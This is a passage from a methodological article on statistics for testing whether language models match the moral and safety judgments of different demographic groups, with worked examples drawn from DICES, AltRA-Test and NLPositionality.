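where x is the predictor's rating of an item, y is the group's mean rating, x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all items, and Σ adds up over the items. Because the formula subtracts each side's own average, it misses any constant difference in severity. Imagine four acts that a predictor rates 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale of wrongness. One group's means are also 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another's are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1 for both groups, although the predictor rates every act two points too leniently for the second. (These ratings are invented.)

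GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of .95 with people's, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that the correlation held across demographic groups. That could be true even if some groups were consistently stricter than the model. The original paper, *Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023), used text-davinci-003, one of the two models in Grizzard's later study of 60 situations. According to Ohio State University, one of those models used only nine different scores for all the situations and the other only 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The models therefore gave identical ratings to situations that people saw as very different.

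Correlation can also show a gap between two groups when the predictor's errors are equally large for both. If one group rates all the acts on a list about equally wrong, small errors will scramble their order and lower the correlation. The same errors barely affect the correlation for a group whose ratings vary widely.

Mean absolute error measures the distance directly:

mean absolute error = the average, over items, of |predictor's rating − group's mean rating|.

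In the invented example, it is 0 for the first group and 2 for the second. Leonardelli and colleagues make errors comparable across scales of different lengths by dividing the absolute error by the scale's range. A one-point error then counts as 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 6 but 0.1 on a scale from −5 to 5.

A predictor that is too strict for one group and too lenient for another can have the same mean absolute error for both, so the average signed difference is worth reporting too. For moral judgments, the signed difference is often more interesting because it shows which group's judgments are more lenient than the model's. Neither measure can distinguish a group whose members all choose 4 from one in which half choose 1 and half choose 7.

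### The spread of a group's answers

A predictor that outputs shares, such as "70% will call this wrong", can represent disagreement. The simplest way to score it is the distance used in the ten-item case, which extends to any number of labels. Researchers often add up the absolute differences over all the labels, which gives the Manhattan distance. On yes-or-no items this counts every error twice, once for yes and once for no, so a distance of 0.26 becomes 0.52. Half the Manhattan distance is the total variation distance. Readers who compare two papers need to check which distance each one uses.

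*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives an alternative, the soft Brier score, which sums the squared differences over all labels. Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones.

Jensen-Shannon distance is also common. Write p for the predicted shares, q for the group's shares, and m for the average of the two. Then

KL(p, m) = Σ p × log₂(p ÷ m),

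Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)),

where Σ now adds up over the possible answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how surprising a set of answers would be to someone who expected a different one. As *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) explains, the Jensen-Shannon distance is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which of the two spreads comes first, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Plain KL has neither property. It becomes infinite when a predictor gives 0% to an answer that even one person chose, which would happen on all ten items of the invented case.

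The Jensen-Shannon distance has an upper limit of 1 only with base-2 logarithms, because the quantity under the square root can reach log 2, as *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves. Some authors report the Jensen-Shannon *divergence*, which omits the square root. A divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a distance of 0.22, so confusing the two makes a predictor look much better or worse than it is.

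Leonardelli and colleagues used cross-entropy in earlier rounds of their competition. They dropped it after co-author Giulia Rizzi and others showed in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively. They replaced it with Manhattan distance for unordered labels. For ratings on a scale, they chose the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two answers are and is also used on opinion polls. Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers, so if everyone in a group chooses 7, predicting that everyone will choose 6 scores as badly as predicting that everyone will choose 1.

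All these measures reward a predictor for hedging. In the ten-item example, the predictor could output a 75% share for the answer it would have given, instead of a bare verdict. It would still pick the same side on every item and have no new information about either group.

| Measure (lower is better) | A, bare verdicts | B, bare verdicts | A, "75%" | B, "75%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the share | 0.260 | 0.420 | 0.250 | 0.170 |
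| Soft Brier score | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.205 | 0.065 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.356 | 0.501 | 0.253 | 0.153 |

When the predictor gives bare verdicts, it serves group B worse on every measure, though only slightly worse on the soft Brier score, which penalizes it for being confidently wrong about group A on two items. When it outputs "75%" instead, it serves group A worse on every measure. A 6 to 4 split is far from a bare verdict and fairly close to 75%. The measured gap therefore depends partly on how confident the predictor's outputs are, so a tester comparing two models should make sure that both output shares or neither does.

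*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) uses another measure, which isolates the amount of disagreement by subtracting the entropy of people's answers from the entropy of the model's answers. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and, on a yes-or-no item, 1 bit when they split evenly. The bare verdicts have an entropy of 0, compared with 0.47 for group A and 0.97 for group B, so the predictor understates disagreement in both groups, and much more in group B. The measure doesn't account for which side the predictor takes, so the result would be the same if every verdict were reversed.

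### Summarizing many groups

With two groups, a reader can compare two scores. With 21 countries or 30 intersections, it helps to reduce the scores to one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected formulas that papers and software tools use for this purpose, including the largest gap and the ratio. They added the variance, whose square root is the standard deviation, although they hadn't found anyone using it this way. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) also uses the score of the worst group. The formulas are:

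- largest gap = best group's score − worst group's score
- ratio = best group's score ÷ worst group's score
- worst group = the lowest score of any group
- standard deviation = √(Σ(score − mean score)² ÷ (number of groups − 1)).

The table applies them to three invented predictors, each with its accuracy in four groups.

| Predictor | Accuracy by group | Largest gap | Ratio | Worst group | Standard deviation |
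|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84, 84, 84, 62 | 22 | 1.35 | 62 | 11 |
| Q | 84, 62, 62, 62 | 22 | 1.35 | 62 | 11 |
| R | 62, 62, 62, 62 | 0 | 1.00 | 62 | 0 |

Predictor P fails one group and predictor Q fails three, but all four summaries are the same for both. The first three leave out every group between the extremes. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) found the same problem with ratios in tests of identity-verification systems: error rates in the proportions 1:1:2:3 and 1:1:3:3 got the same score, although the third group was worse off in the second case. The standard deviation uses every group, but it doesn't show whether one group is far below the others or far above them.

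Predictor R scores perfectly on three of the summaries because it fits every group equally badly. Only the worst-group score shows that this equality helps no group, but that score doesn't reflect how well predictor P fits three of the groups. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) also focuses on the worst case and cites the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. However, its measure is the ratio between the worst and the best group, so predictor R would score better than predictor P. That seems hard to reconcile with Rawls, since predictor R is worse than predictor P for three groups and better for none.

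Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether the tester counts successes or failures. Accuracies of 98% and 96% give a ratio of 1.02, so the two groups look nearly equal, but the corresponding error rates of 2% and 4% give a ratio of 2.

When summaries conflict, a tester can measure how much they disagree. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* puts different metrics on a common scale from 0 to 1 and averages the gap between two of them on the same groups. That doesn't settle which metric to trust, so it's better to publish every group's score and ceiling next to any summary. A ranking by raw individual accuracy will often put the most divided group last, as it did with group B, whatever the predictor does.

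Lum and colleagues also showed that all the summaries they studied exaggerate inequality, especially when the groups are small. Chance pushes some groups' scores up and others down, and a summary of differences counts this as inequality. For the variance they give the exact relation:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance of the groups' scores.

In one of their simulations, 5,000 people belong to 100 groups of 50, and the model's true accuracy is 80% for every group. The sampling variance of a group's score is then 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.0032, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points (calculated from their settings). The groups would appear to differ by that much even though the model is equally accurate for all of them. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance between groups corrects for this. Without this correction,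 splitting the same panel by 21 countries instead of 8 regions will tend to show more inequality simply because the groups are smaller.

### Why traits help more with groups than with individuals

The choice of target also affects whether a rater's traits seem worth knowing. *NUTMEG* (2025) notes that demographics explain little of the variation between raters in some datasets and a good deal in others. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (October 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that some of the mixed evidence comes from scoring individual predictions. They used DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, another dataset in which raters with recorded traits judged how offensive a text was. Items in their test sets had an average of 81 ratings in DICES, 33 in D3CODE and 9 in POPQUORN.

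Nine language models received three versions of the task. The first contained only the text. The second added the rater's demographic profile, and the third also asked the model to reason, before answering, about how people with that profile might read the text. Every version produced a yes-or-no prediction for each rater.

They then scored these predictions at three levels. At the individual level, they compared each prediction with that rater's label. At the group level, they averaged the predictions and the labels of one group's members on one item and compared the two averages. At the population level, they did the same for all the item's raters. The table shows averages over all nine models and the three datasets. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted and the real share.

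| Level and measure | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: balanced accuracy | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Group: balanced accuracy | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Group: mean squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Population: balanced accuracy | 67.3% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Population: mean squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

The profile made practically no difference for individuals. For groups and the whole population, it clearly reduced the squared error but improved balanced accuracy only slightly.

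Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting a judgment into three parts: how people in general see the item, how the rater's demographic profile shifts that view, and a remainder that is peculiar to the rater. Knowing the profile can help with the first two parts but not with the third. For the average of n raters,

expected squared error = reducible error + σ² ÷ n,

where σ² is the variance of the remainder. The reducible error is the distance between the predictor's average and the average that the item and the profiles would lead us to expect. The other term is noise that no model can predict from this information. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n because the raters' peculiarities cancel out. The formula assumes that the remainders are independent and equally variable. The second assumption can't be exactly right for yes-or-no labels, whose variance is 0.25 at an even split but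 only 0.09 at 9 to 1.

The personal part of the variation is large. Within an item, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. The overall agreement rates give a rough upper limit on the ceiling. If a share s of raters give one answer and the rest give the other, two raters chosen at random agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is 63% when s is 75% and 71% when s is 82%. A predictor that gives one verdict per item could therefore match at most about 75% to 82% of these labels.

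A trait that explains only 6.2% of the variation can go with a large difference between groups. In an invented example, 25% of raters call a post offensive, and the panel consists of two groups of equal size. If group membership explains 6.2% of the variation, about 36% of one group and 14% of the other call the post offensive. Most people in both groups say it isn't, so the best verdict for any individual is "not offensive" whether or not the predictor knows the group, and its accuracy is 75% either way. But a predictor that ignores the groups and outputs 25% for both is off by about 11 points for each group.

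The formula shows the same thing in squared error. The predictor that outputs 25% for everyone has a reducible error of 0.0116, and the noise for one rater is 0.1759. Learning the groups' true shares removes the reducible part:

| Raters averaged | Error without the trait | Error with the trait | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1759 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.0204 | 0.0088 | 57% |

The trait is worth exactly as much in both rows, 0.0116, but in the first row noise hides most of it.

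This explanation doesn't account for all of the results. The noise term is the same for every version of the task, so it cancels when we subtract one version's error from another's. Less noise alone should therefore not make the reduction in error larger, yet adding the profile reduced the squared error by 0.033 for groups and by 0.059 for the whole population. In the invented illustration, the trait would not help at the population level, where 25% was already the right answer.

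Wang and colleagues found that profiles also improved the models' estimates of what share of a broad public would find the text offensive. Without a profile, the models put this share below 10% for 37% of the items. With a profile and reasoning, they did so for 26%. The actual share was below 10% for 17% of the items. Mentioning a particular person apparently made the models less likely to predict that nearly everyone would agree.

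Part of the improvement may also come from hedging. The four models that Wang and colleagues trained for this task always chose their most likely output. Without profiles, such a model gives all the raters of an item the same verdict, so its predicted share is either 0% or 100%. With profiles, some verdicts differ between raters and the average falls in between. That alone can greatly reduce the error, as the "75%" example showed. The results for the trained models are consistent with this. With profiles, their squared error at the group level fell from 0.198 to about 0.18, but their balanced accuracy, which measures only whether the predicted majority is right, stayed at 63%.

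There is also some evidence of real knowledge about groups. When the models reasoned about the profile, their predictions of which groups are generally stricter or more lenient matched the data better than those of the other versions. The prompted models were less than 4 percentage points better than chance at the harder task of predicting which texts a group would react to unusually. Shuffling the profiles at random among the raters would show how much of the improvement depends on the profiles being true.

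The group-level scores in this study are averages over all groups, so they don't show which groups the models fit worst. Wang and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment, where they trained a model on D3CODE without raters from Brazil or Oceania, raters over 50, or raters from certain other groups, and then tested it on both seen and unseen groups. Its group-level balanced accuracy was 57% on both, but its mean squared error was higher on the unseen groups (0.310 against 0.255). The model may have misjudged how divided the unseen groups were. But if those groups had fewer raters per item, the noise term σ² ÷ n would also be larger for them, which would explain some of the difference regardless of the model.

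## Telling a real gap from sampling noise

Lum and colleagues showed that a predictor's measured accuracy can differ between groups by chance even when its true accuracy is the same for all of them. A tester therefore has to know how large a gap chance alone would produce before believing that a measured gap is real.

### How far apart equal groups can look

Suppose that a predictor's true accuracy is 70% for each of ten groups, and that the tester has 100 independent judgments from each. The standard error of a group's score, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is

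√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 4.6 percentage points.

The best and worst of ten such scores differ by 3.08 standard errors on average, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 14 points. With 1,000 judgments per group, the expected gap is still about 4.5 points. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of groups, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Groups | Expected largest gap, 100 judgments each | Expected largest gap, 1,000 judgments each |
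|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 10.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 14.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 30 | 18.7 points | 5.9 points |

Halving the gap expected from chance takes four times as many judgments. Chance has also usually pushed the lowest-scoring group below its true accuracy. If the predictor's true accuracy is 70% for each of ten groups, and each group has 100 judgments, the lowest score will average about 63%, but the group that got it would probably score close to 70% on a second sample. A tester who chooses the worst group after seeing the scores should therefore test it again on fresh judgments before trying to explain why the predictor fails it.

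### Why small groups get lower correlations

Noise makes accuracy scores vary in both directions, but it pushes correlations down, because the average of a few ratings still contains personal quirks that a predictor can't match. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called *attenuation*, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

The true correlation is the one we would find with the average of an unlimited number of group members. Reliability is the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate panels of the same size from the same group. (The full formula also includes the predictor's own reliability, which is 1 if it always gives the same answer to the same item.) The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability grows with the number of raters n, starting from the reliability ρ of a single rater:

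reliability of n raters = n × ρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

In an invented example, the true correlation is 0.75 and a single rater's reliability is 0.4.

| Raters per item | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

A predictor could thus get 0.57 for a group with two raters per item and 0.73 for a group with 30, although it fits both equally well. Dividing each observed correlation by √reliability recovers 0.75 for both groups, but the result can exceed 1 and is unstable when reliability is low or estimated from a handful of people. It is simpler to draw many random panels from the larger group, each as big as the smaller group, and average their correlations.

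Equal numbers of raters don't solve the whole problem, because members of some groups agree less with each other. Among the DICES raters, alpha was 0.238 for the 12 Latine women and 0.073 for the nine Asian women. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, which is roughly right, the groups' average ratings have reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.41. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.6 with both groups' views would then have observed correlations of 0.53 and 0.39.

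### Why 1,000 judgments can be worth 200

The standard error above assumes independent judgments, but panels rarely supply them. A rater who calls nearly everything unsafe will disagree with a lenient predictor hundreds of times, and all those mismatches tell us about one person. Similarly, one confusingly worded item can produce mismatches with many raters at once. The variance of a group's score therefore has three parts:

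variance = between-rater variance ÷ raters + between-item variance ÷ items + remaining variance ÷ judgments.

Imagine that ten raters from a group each judge the same 100 items, and that the predictor matches 70% of their 1,000 judgments. The total variance of a single match is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Say that 5% of it lies between raters, 20% between items, and 75% in the remainder (these shares are invented). The variance of the score is

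0.21 × (0.05 ÷ 10 + 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.75 ÷ 1,000) = 0.21 × 0.00775,

which is what 1 ÷ 0.00775 = 129 independent judgments would give. This number is the *effective sample size*.

If all groups judge the same items and the same items are difficult for every group, the item part of the error shifts every group's score equally and doesn't affect the gap between groups. The effective sample size for comparing groups is then 174. The highest and lowest scores among ten such groups would differ by about 11 points by chance, rather than the 4.5 points that the count of 1,000 suggests.

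Having these ten raters judge more items would barely help, because their judgments can't be worth more than 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 independent ones, however many items they judge. If 100 raters judged ten of the items each, the same total of 1,000 judgments would be worth about 800 independent ones.

### Shuffling the group labels

When Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled demographic profiles to check whether a grouping matters, they were using a *permutation test*. The same test can measure how large a gap in a predictor's scores chance would produce with the actual raters and items:

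1. Calculate the gap with the real group labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the raters. Keep each rater's judgments together and leave the group sizes unchanged.
3. Recalculate the gap for these random groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Divide (1 + the number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) by (1 + the number of shuffles).

The result is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if group membership had nothing to do with the judgments. The random groups are the same sizes as the real ones and are drawn from the same people, so attenuation and strict or lenient raters affect the shuffled gaps too.

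The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. If a tester shuffled labels over single judgments, every random group would contain a few judgments from everybody, and chance gaps would look much too small. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, compares matched sets of cases, so it shuffles labels only within each set. It also warns against using the distance between a set's highest and lowest scores as the test statistic. Shuffling within the set doesn't change either score, so the p-value is always 1, whether or not the gap is real. The benchmark uses the range of the groups' average scores instead.

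Shuffling can also take too long on large datasets. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studies whether rater groups explain polarized ratings, abandoned a permutation test for this reason. It instead compares the real groups with random ones using a test of means, which requires more assumptions, including that each group has enough ratings.

A small p-value can come from disagreement within a group rather than from a poor fit by the predictor. The test assumes that group labels carry no information about the judgments, and a group whose members agree unusually little breaks that assumption. Its average is noisy, and that alone can push its correlation outside the shuffled range.

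### Resampling raters and items

A permutation test shows whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, but not how large the real gap is likely to be. For that, a tester can use the *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing a new sample by drawing repeatedly from the old one:

1. In each group, draw as many raters as the group has, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
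2. Draw as many items as the test has, also with replacement, and use the same draw for every group.
3. Recalculate the gap from the drawn raters' judgments of the drawn items.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Many analyses resample only the items. Their intervals show how the gap might change with new items and the same raters, which is rarely what readers want to know. Resampling both items and raters is conservative, since it gives an interval that is somewhat too wide. But it can't make up for a tiny group. With four raters, it can only reuse the same four people, so the interval will probably be too narrow.

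The bootstrap works well for a gap between two groups that the tester chose in advance. It works badly for the largest of many gaps, because resampling adds noise that widens the largest gap, so a permutation test is better there.

### Comparing two correlations

When a tester compares a predictor's correlations with two groups, both use the same predictor ratings, and the groups' average ratings usually resemble each other. The chance errors in the two correlations therefore tend to rise and fall together, and the ordinary test for independent correlations misses real differences. James Steiger published a test for this situation in 1980:

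Z = (z_A − z_B) × √(N − 3) ÷ √(2 − 2s).

N is the number of items. Each z is a transformed correlation, ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which has a roughly normal error. The term s estimates how strongly the two errors go together:

s = [r_AB × (1 − 2r̄²) − ½ × r̄² × (1 − 2r̄² − r_AB²)] ÷ (1 − r̄²)²,

where r̄ is the average of the two correlations and r_AB is the correlation between the two groups' average ratings.

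In an invented example with 350 items, a predictor correlates at 0.60 with group A and 0.50 with group B, and the two groups correlate at 0.80 with each other. Then s is 0.73 and Z is 3.6 (p = 0.0003). The test for independent correlations would give a Z of only 1.9 (p = 0.06).

The number of raters doesn't appear in these formulas. Steiger's test treats the two panels as fixed and accounts only for chance in which items were sampled, so a small p-value doesn't show that other members of the same groups would produce the same difference.

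### Many groups, many tests

With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) used it when testing whether language models that imitate individuals drift toward the average of the person's demographic group. Seven models and six traits made 42 tests, so the threshold fell from 5% to about 0.1%. The results for five of the seven models remained significant.

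A stricter threshold requires more shuffles. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1 ÷ (B + 1), so a tester needs at least 839 shuffles to reach 0.05 ÷ 42. *Alignment by Stereotyping* used 10,000.

Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real gaps. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 ÷ m, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. For exploration, it may be enough to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, as the Benjamini-Hochberg method does. A tester who only wants to know whether the predictor's fit differs between any of the groups can run a single permutation test on the largest gap, with no correction needed.

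### Pulling small groups toward the mean

A *multilevel model* estimates all groups together. It has separate terms for groups, raters and items, so it handles clustered judgments, and it moves each group's estimate toward the overall mean by an amount that depends on how noisy the group's score is:

estimate = overall mean + w × (group's score − overall mean),

w = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + squared standard error of the group's score).

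In an invented example, groups' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 70%, and two groups both score 58%. The small group's score has a standard error of 6 points, so the weight on its own score is w = 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2 and its estimate is 67.6%. The large group's standard error is 2 points, so w is 0.69 and its estimate is 61.7%. Under this model, sampling noise accounts for most of the small group's 12-point shortfall from the mean.

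Homan and colleagues used a model of this kind to study the joint effects of race and gender in DICES. The method produces fewer false alarms and smaller errors on average, but it can hide the fact that the predictor really does serve a small group badly. Readers can check for this if the tester also publishes the original scores.

### GPT-4 and ten groups of DICES raters

Movva and colleagues used the 350-item DICES set to test whether models fit some groups better than others. They had five models rate every conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers chose the prompt on the separate 990-item set, so tuning it couldn't inflate the results. All five models date from before 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the statistical problems are the same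 for newer models.

The study first compared each model's ratings with the share of the 112 raters who had called a conversation unsafe. GPT-4 did best when it analyzed the conversation before rating it. With its ratings reduced to "safe" and "unsafe", it had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' average, compared with 0.51 for the median rater. That put GPT-4 at the 81st percentile of the raters.

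Much of this is attenuation, since one person's answers are noisy and noise lowers their correlation with the average. When Movva and colleagues randomly split the raters in half, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.95. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single rater's reliability is then about 0.25, so we would expect one person's answers to correlate with the average at about √0.25 = 0.50, close to the typical rater's 0.51. The average of three random raters reached 0.72, so GPT-4 did about as well as somewhere between one and two raters.

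Because the raters' average is so reliable, noise in it can't explain GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations as safe when most raters called them unsafe, and in 17 of these a user had asked for advice and received a harmless reply. GPT-4 rated another 21 as unsafe when most raters called them safe, and in 15 of these the chatbot had voiced a stereotype or failed to object to a hateful remark.

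Next, they calculated GPT-4's correlation with the average rating of each of ten race-gender groups, and compared it with 5,000 shuffles of the raters' demographics. All ten correlations fell within the range that contained 99% of the shuffled results, even though this threshold is more lenient than usual, allowing up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm across the ten groups.

The ranges were wide. The range for Latine women ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4's true correlation with a group of that size would have to be about 0.10 above or below the midpoint of 0.54 for the test to have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference. That midpoint is lower than the whole panel's 0.59 by almost exactly the amount that attenuation predicts for 12 raters with a reliability of 0.25. A tester who compared the raw correlations might have concluded that GPT-4 fits Latine women worse than raters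 in general, even though a random group of 12 raters would show about the same correlation.

The width of the range also shows that Steiger's test can mislead. The test gave a p-value of 0.0003 for the invented correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 on 350 items. Judging by the range for Latine women, two random groups of 12 DICES raters would differ by 0.10 or more roughly one time in twelve. The difference would probably persist if the same 24 people rated new conversations, but it could easily disappear with 24 new people.

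Movva and colleagues conclude that the DICES dataset is too small to show whether GPT-4 fits some groups better than others, and they found the same lack of statistical power for Llama and Gemini. Their result is therefore not evidence of equal fit. The result also covers only correlation, which ignores a constant difference in strictness between a model and a group. White men in DICES called conversations safe far more often than other raters did, so the signed difference between the model's ratings and each group's might have revealed a gap that correlation missed.

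The correlation between each rater's answers and GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 0.107 across the whole panel. Within groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 among Latine women to 0.132 among Asian men. If race and gender explained much of the variation, the standard deviations within groups would generally be smaller.

Based on the same figures, a tester would need about 72 raters in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the groups' average individual correlations. With a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs of ten groups, the number rises to about 150 per group, whereas the DICES groups have 11 members on average.

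Movva and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict disagreement between groups. They asked it to judge, on a five-point scale, which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing White raters with Black, Asian and Latine raters in turn. The correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the real differences were all near zero. It did no better on conversations where the other group's share of "unsafe" verdicts exceeded White raters' by more than 20 percentage points. In an earlier attempt, they had asked for one group's rating at a time, and GPT-4 usually repeated its default rating.

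This target is noisy too, because it is a difference between two averages. Suppose the underlying views of two groups of 24 raters correlate at 0.95 (an invented figure), and single-rater reliability is 0.25. A perfect predictor of the true differences would then correlate at only about 0.53 with the measured differences, and a predictor with a modest true correlation of 0.3 would correlate at about 0.16. But the standard error with 350 conversations is about 0.05, so even modest insight by GPT-4 into these disagreements would probably have been visible.

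### Newer models, tested group by group

*AltRA-Test* evaluates models from 2026 on DICES, but it instead measures whether a model can replace one human rater without greatly reducing agreement among the raters. An earlier method, the ALT-Test, leaves out one rater at a time and tests whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person did. It needs many judgments from each rater. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, and the tests for individual raters were "severely underpowered".

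The new procedure doesn't need to know who gave which label:

1. Draw items with replacement, and for each one draw three human labels at random.
2. Make a copy of these labels in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both versions, and subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed one.
4. Add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), which allows for a small loss of agreement.
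5. Repeat 300 times. The model passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

In simulations with known correct answers and 200 items, 98% of the models that made fewer errors than the human raters passed the test, compared with about 1% of those that made more. But when the simulated raters were split into a large group and a small group with different views, models that followed the large group usually passed and models that followed the small group rarely did. *AltRA-Test* therefore offers a group-wise variant, which draws all three human labels from one group.

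On DICES, 11 models took the pooled test, each with the best of up to five prompting methods. Four passed: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. These four then took the test in each of the 13 single-trait groups. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latine raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

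*AltRA-Test* interprets this as a misalignment with one group that the pooled test averages out. That may be right, but the test is also much harder to pass in some groups than in others. Its proofs imply that, if a model uses each label as often as the raters do, replacing one label in three changes alpha by

⅔ × (model's agreement with the raters − raters' agreement with one another),

with both agreements corrected for chance. A model that labels at random agrees with the raters only at chance level, so it reduces alpha by two thirds. The table applies this to the published alphas (the last three columns are calculations from them).

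| Raters | Human alpha | Permitted loss | Loss from random labels | Agreement a model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.08 |
| Latine | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.167 | 0.14 |
| Black | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.160 | 0.13 |
| White | 0.14 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

To pass among White raters, a model has to agree with them only slightly better than chance. To pass among Latine raters, who agree with one another most, it needs an agreement of 0.14. A model with an agreement of 0.10 in both groups would therefore pass for White raters and fail for Latine raters, even though it fits both equally well. The failures may reflect the stricter standard more than a worse fit, and a pass among White raters is very weak evidence of a good fit.

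*AltRA-Test* recommends the procedure only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that labels at random starts to pass when human agreement is very low. The full DICES panel just reaches 0.20, but eight of the 13 groups fall below it.

The number of tests matters too. Four models tested on 13 groups make 52 tests. Five failed, each with a statistic only slightly below zero. A failure means only that the test couldn't show the model was good enough, not that it showed the model wasn't. If a good enough model had a 95% chance of passing in each group, it would pass all 13 tests only 51% of the time (0.95¹³) if the tests were independent. The real chance would be higher because the groups overlap, but one narrow failure in 13 is still unremarkable. Three models failed in the same group, Latine raters, which looks less like bad luck. But those three results aren't independent, because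 they all depend on the same 22 people. The procedure resamples items and labels but not people, so it can't show whether another 22 Latine raters would give the same result.

The choice of test and the number of human labels per item also affect which models pass. On the same conversations, nine of the 11 models passed the ALT-Test, and two passed a test of whether a model is indistinguishable from a human rater. When the procedure drew ten human labels per item instead of three, three models that had failed the pooled DICES test passed it.

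No other 2026 study appears to report how well current models fit each DICES group. Wang and colleagues scored nine models on DICES at the group level, but averaged the scores over the groups. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, built a benchmark by pairing DICES prompts with demographic descriptions and having GPT-4o and two older open models rate them for safety. They deliberately left out human annotation. GPT-4o's "demographic sensitivity" was low, at 0.12, but this figure measures how much the model's ratings vary with the description. A model could have a low figure and still fit some groups badly.

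## Testing on everyday moral judgments re-rated by a wider public

DICES mixes moral judgments with questions of fact and company policy, and its raters come from only two countries. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) used more clearly moral material. They asked volunteers around the world to rate everyday actions, such as going to church or telling a woman what to do, and measured how closely two AI models matched each group's ratings. In social research, "positionality" means the perspective people have because of their background.

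### Re-rating 300 everyday actions

The actions came from Social Chemistry, a 2020 dataset in which crowd workers judged how acceptable everyday behavior is. The workers were mostly female, White, college-educated, American and aged 30 to 39. The dataset also includes an estimate of the share of the public that would agree with each judgment. Santy and colleagues chose 300 actions with estimates of about 50%, divided equally among types of moral concern, such as care and loyalty.

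Choosing contested actions makes differences between groups easier to find. But if the estimates reflect what American crowd workers expected, they will miss actions that Americans agree about and people elsewhere don't. The 300 actions may therefore leave out some of the sharpest differences between countries.

The test had three steps:

1. Volunteers described their background and rated up to 25 actions each on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The instructions asked them for "what you think about the situation in general from an ethical perspective".
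2. For each group, the researchers averaged the members' ratings of every action.
3. They calculated the correlation between these averages and three sets of judgments: the original Social Chemistry labels, Delphi's output and GPT-4's output.

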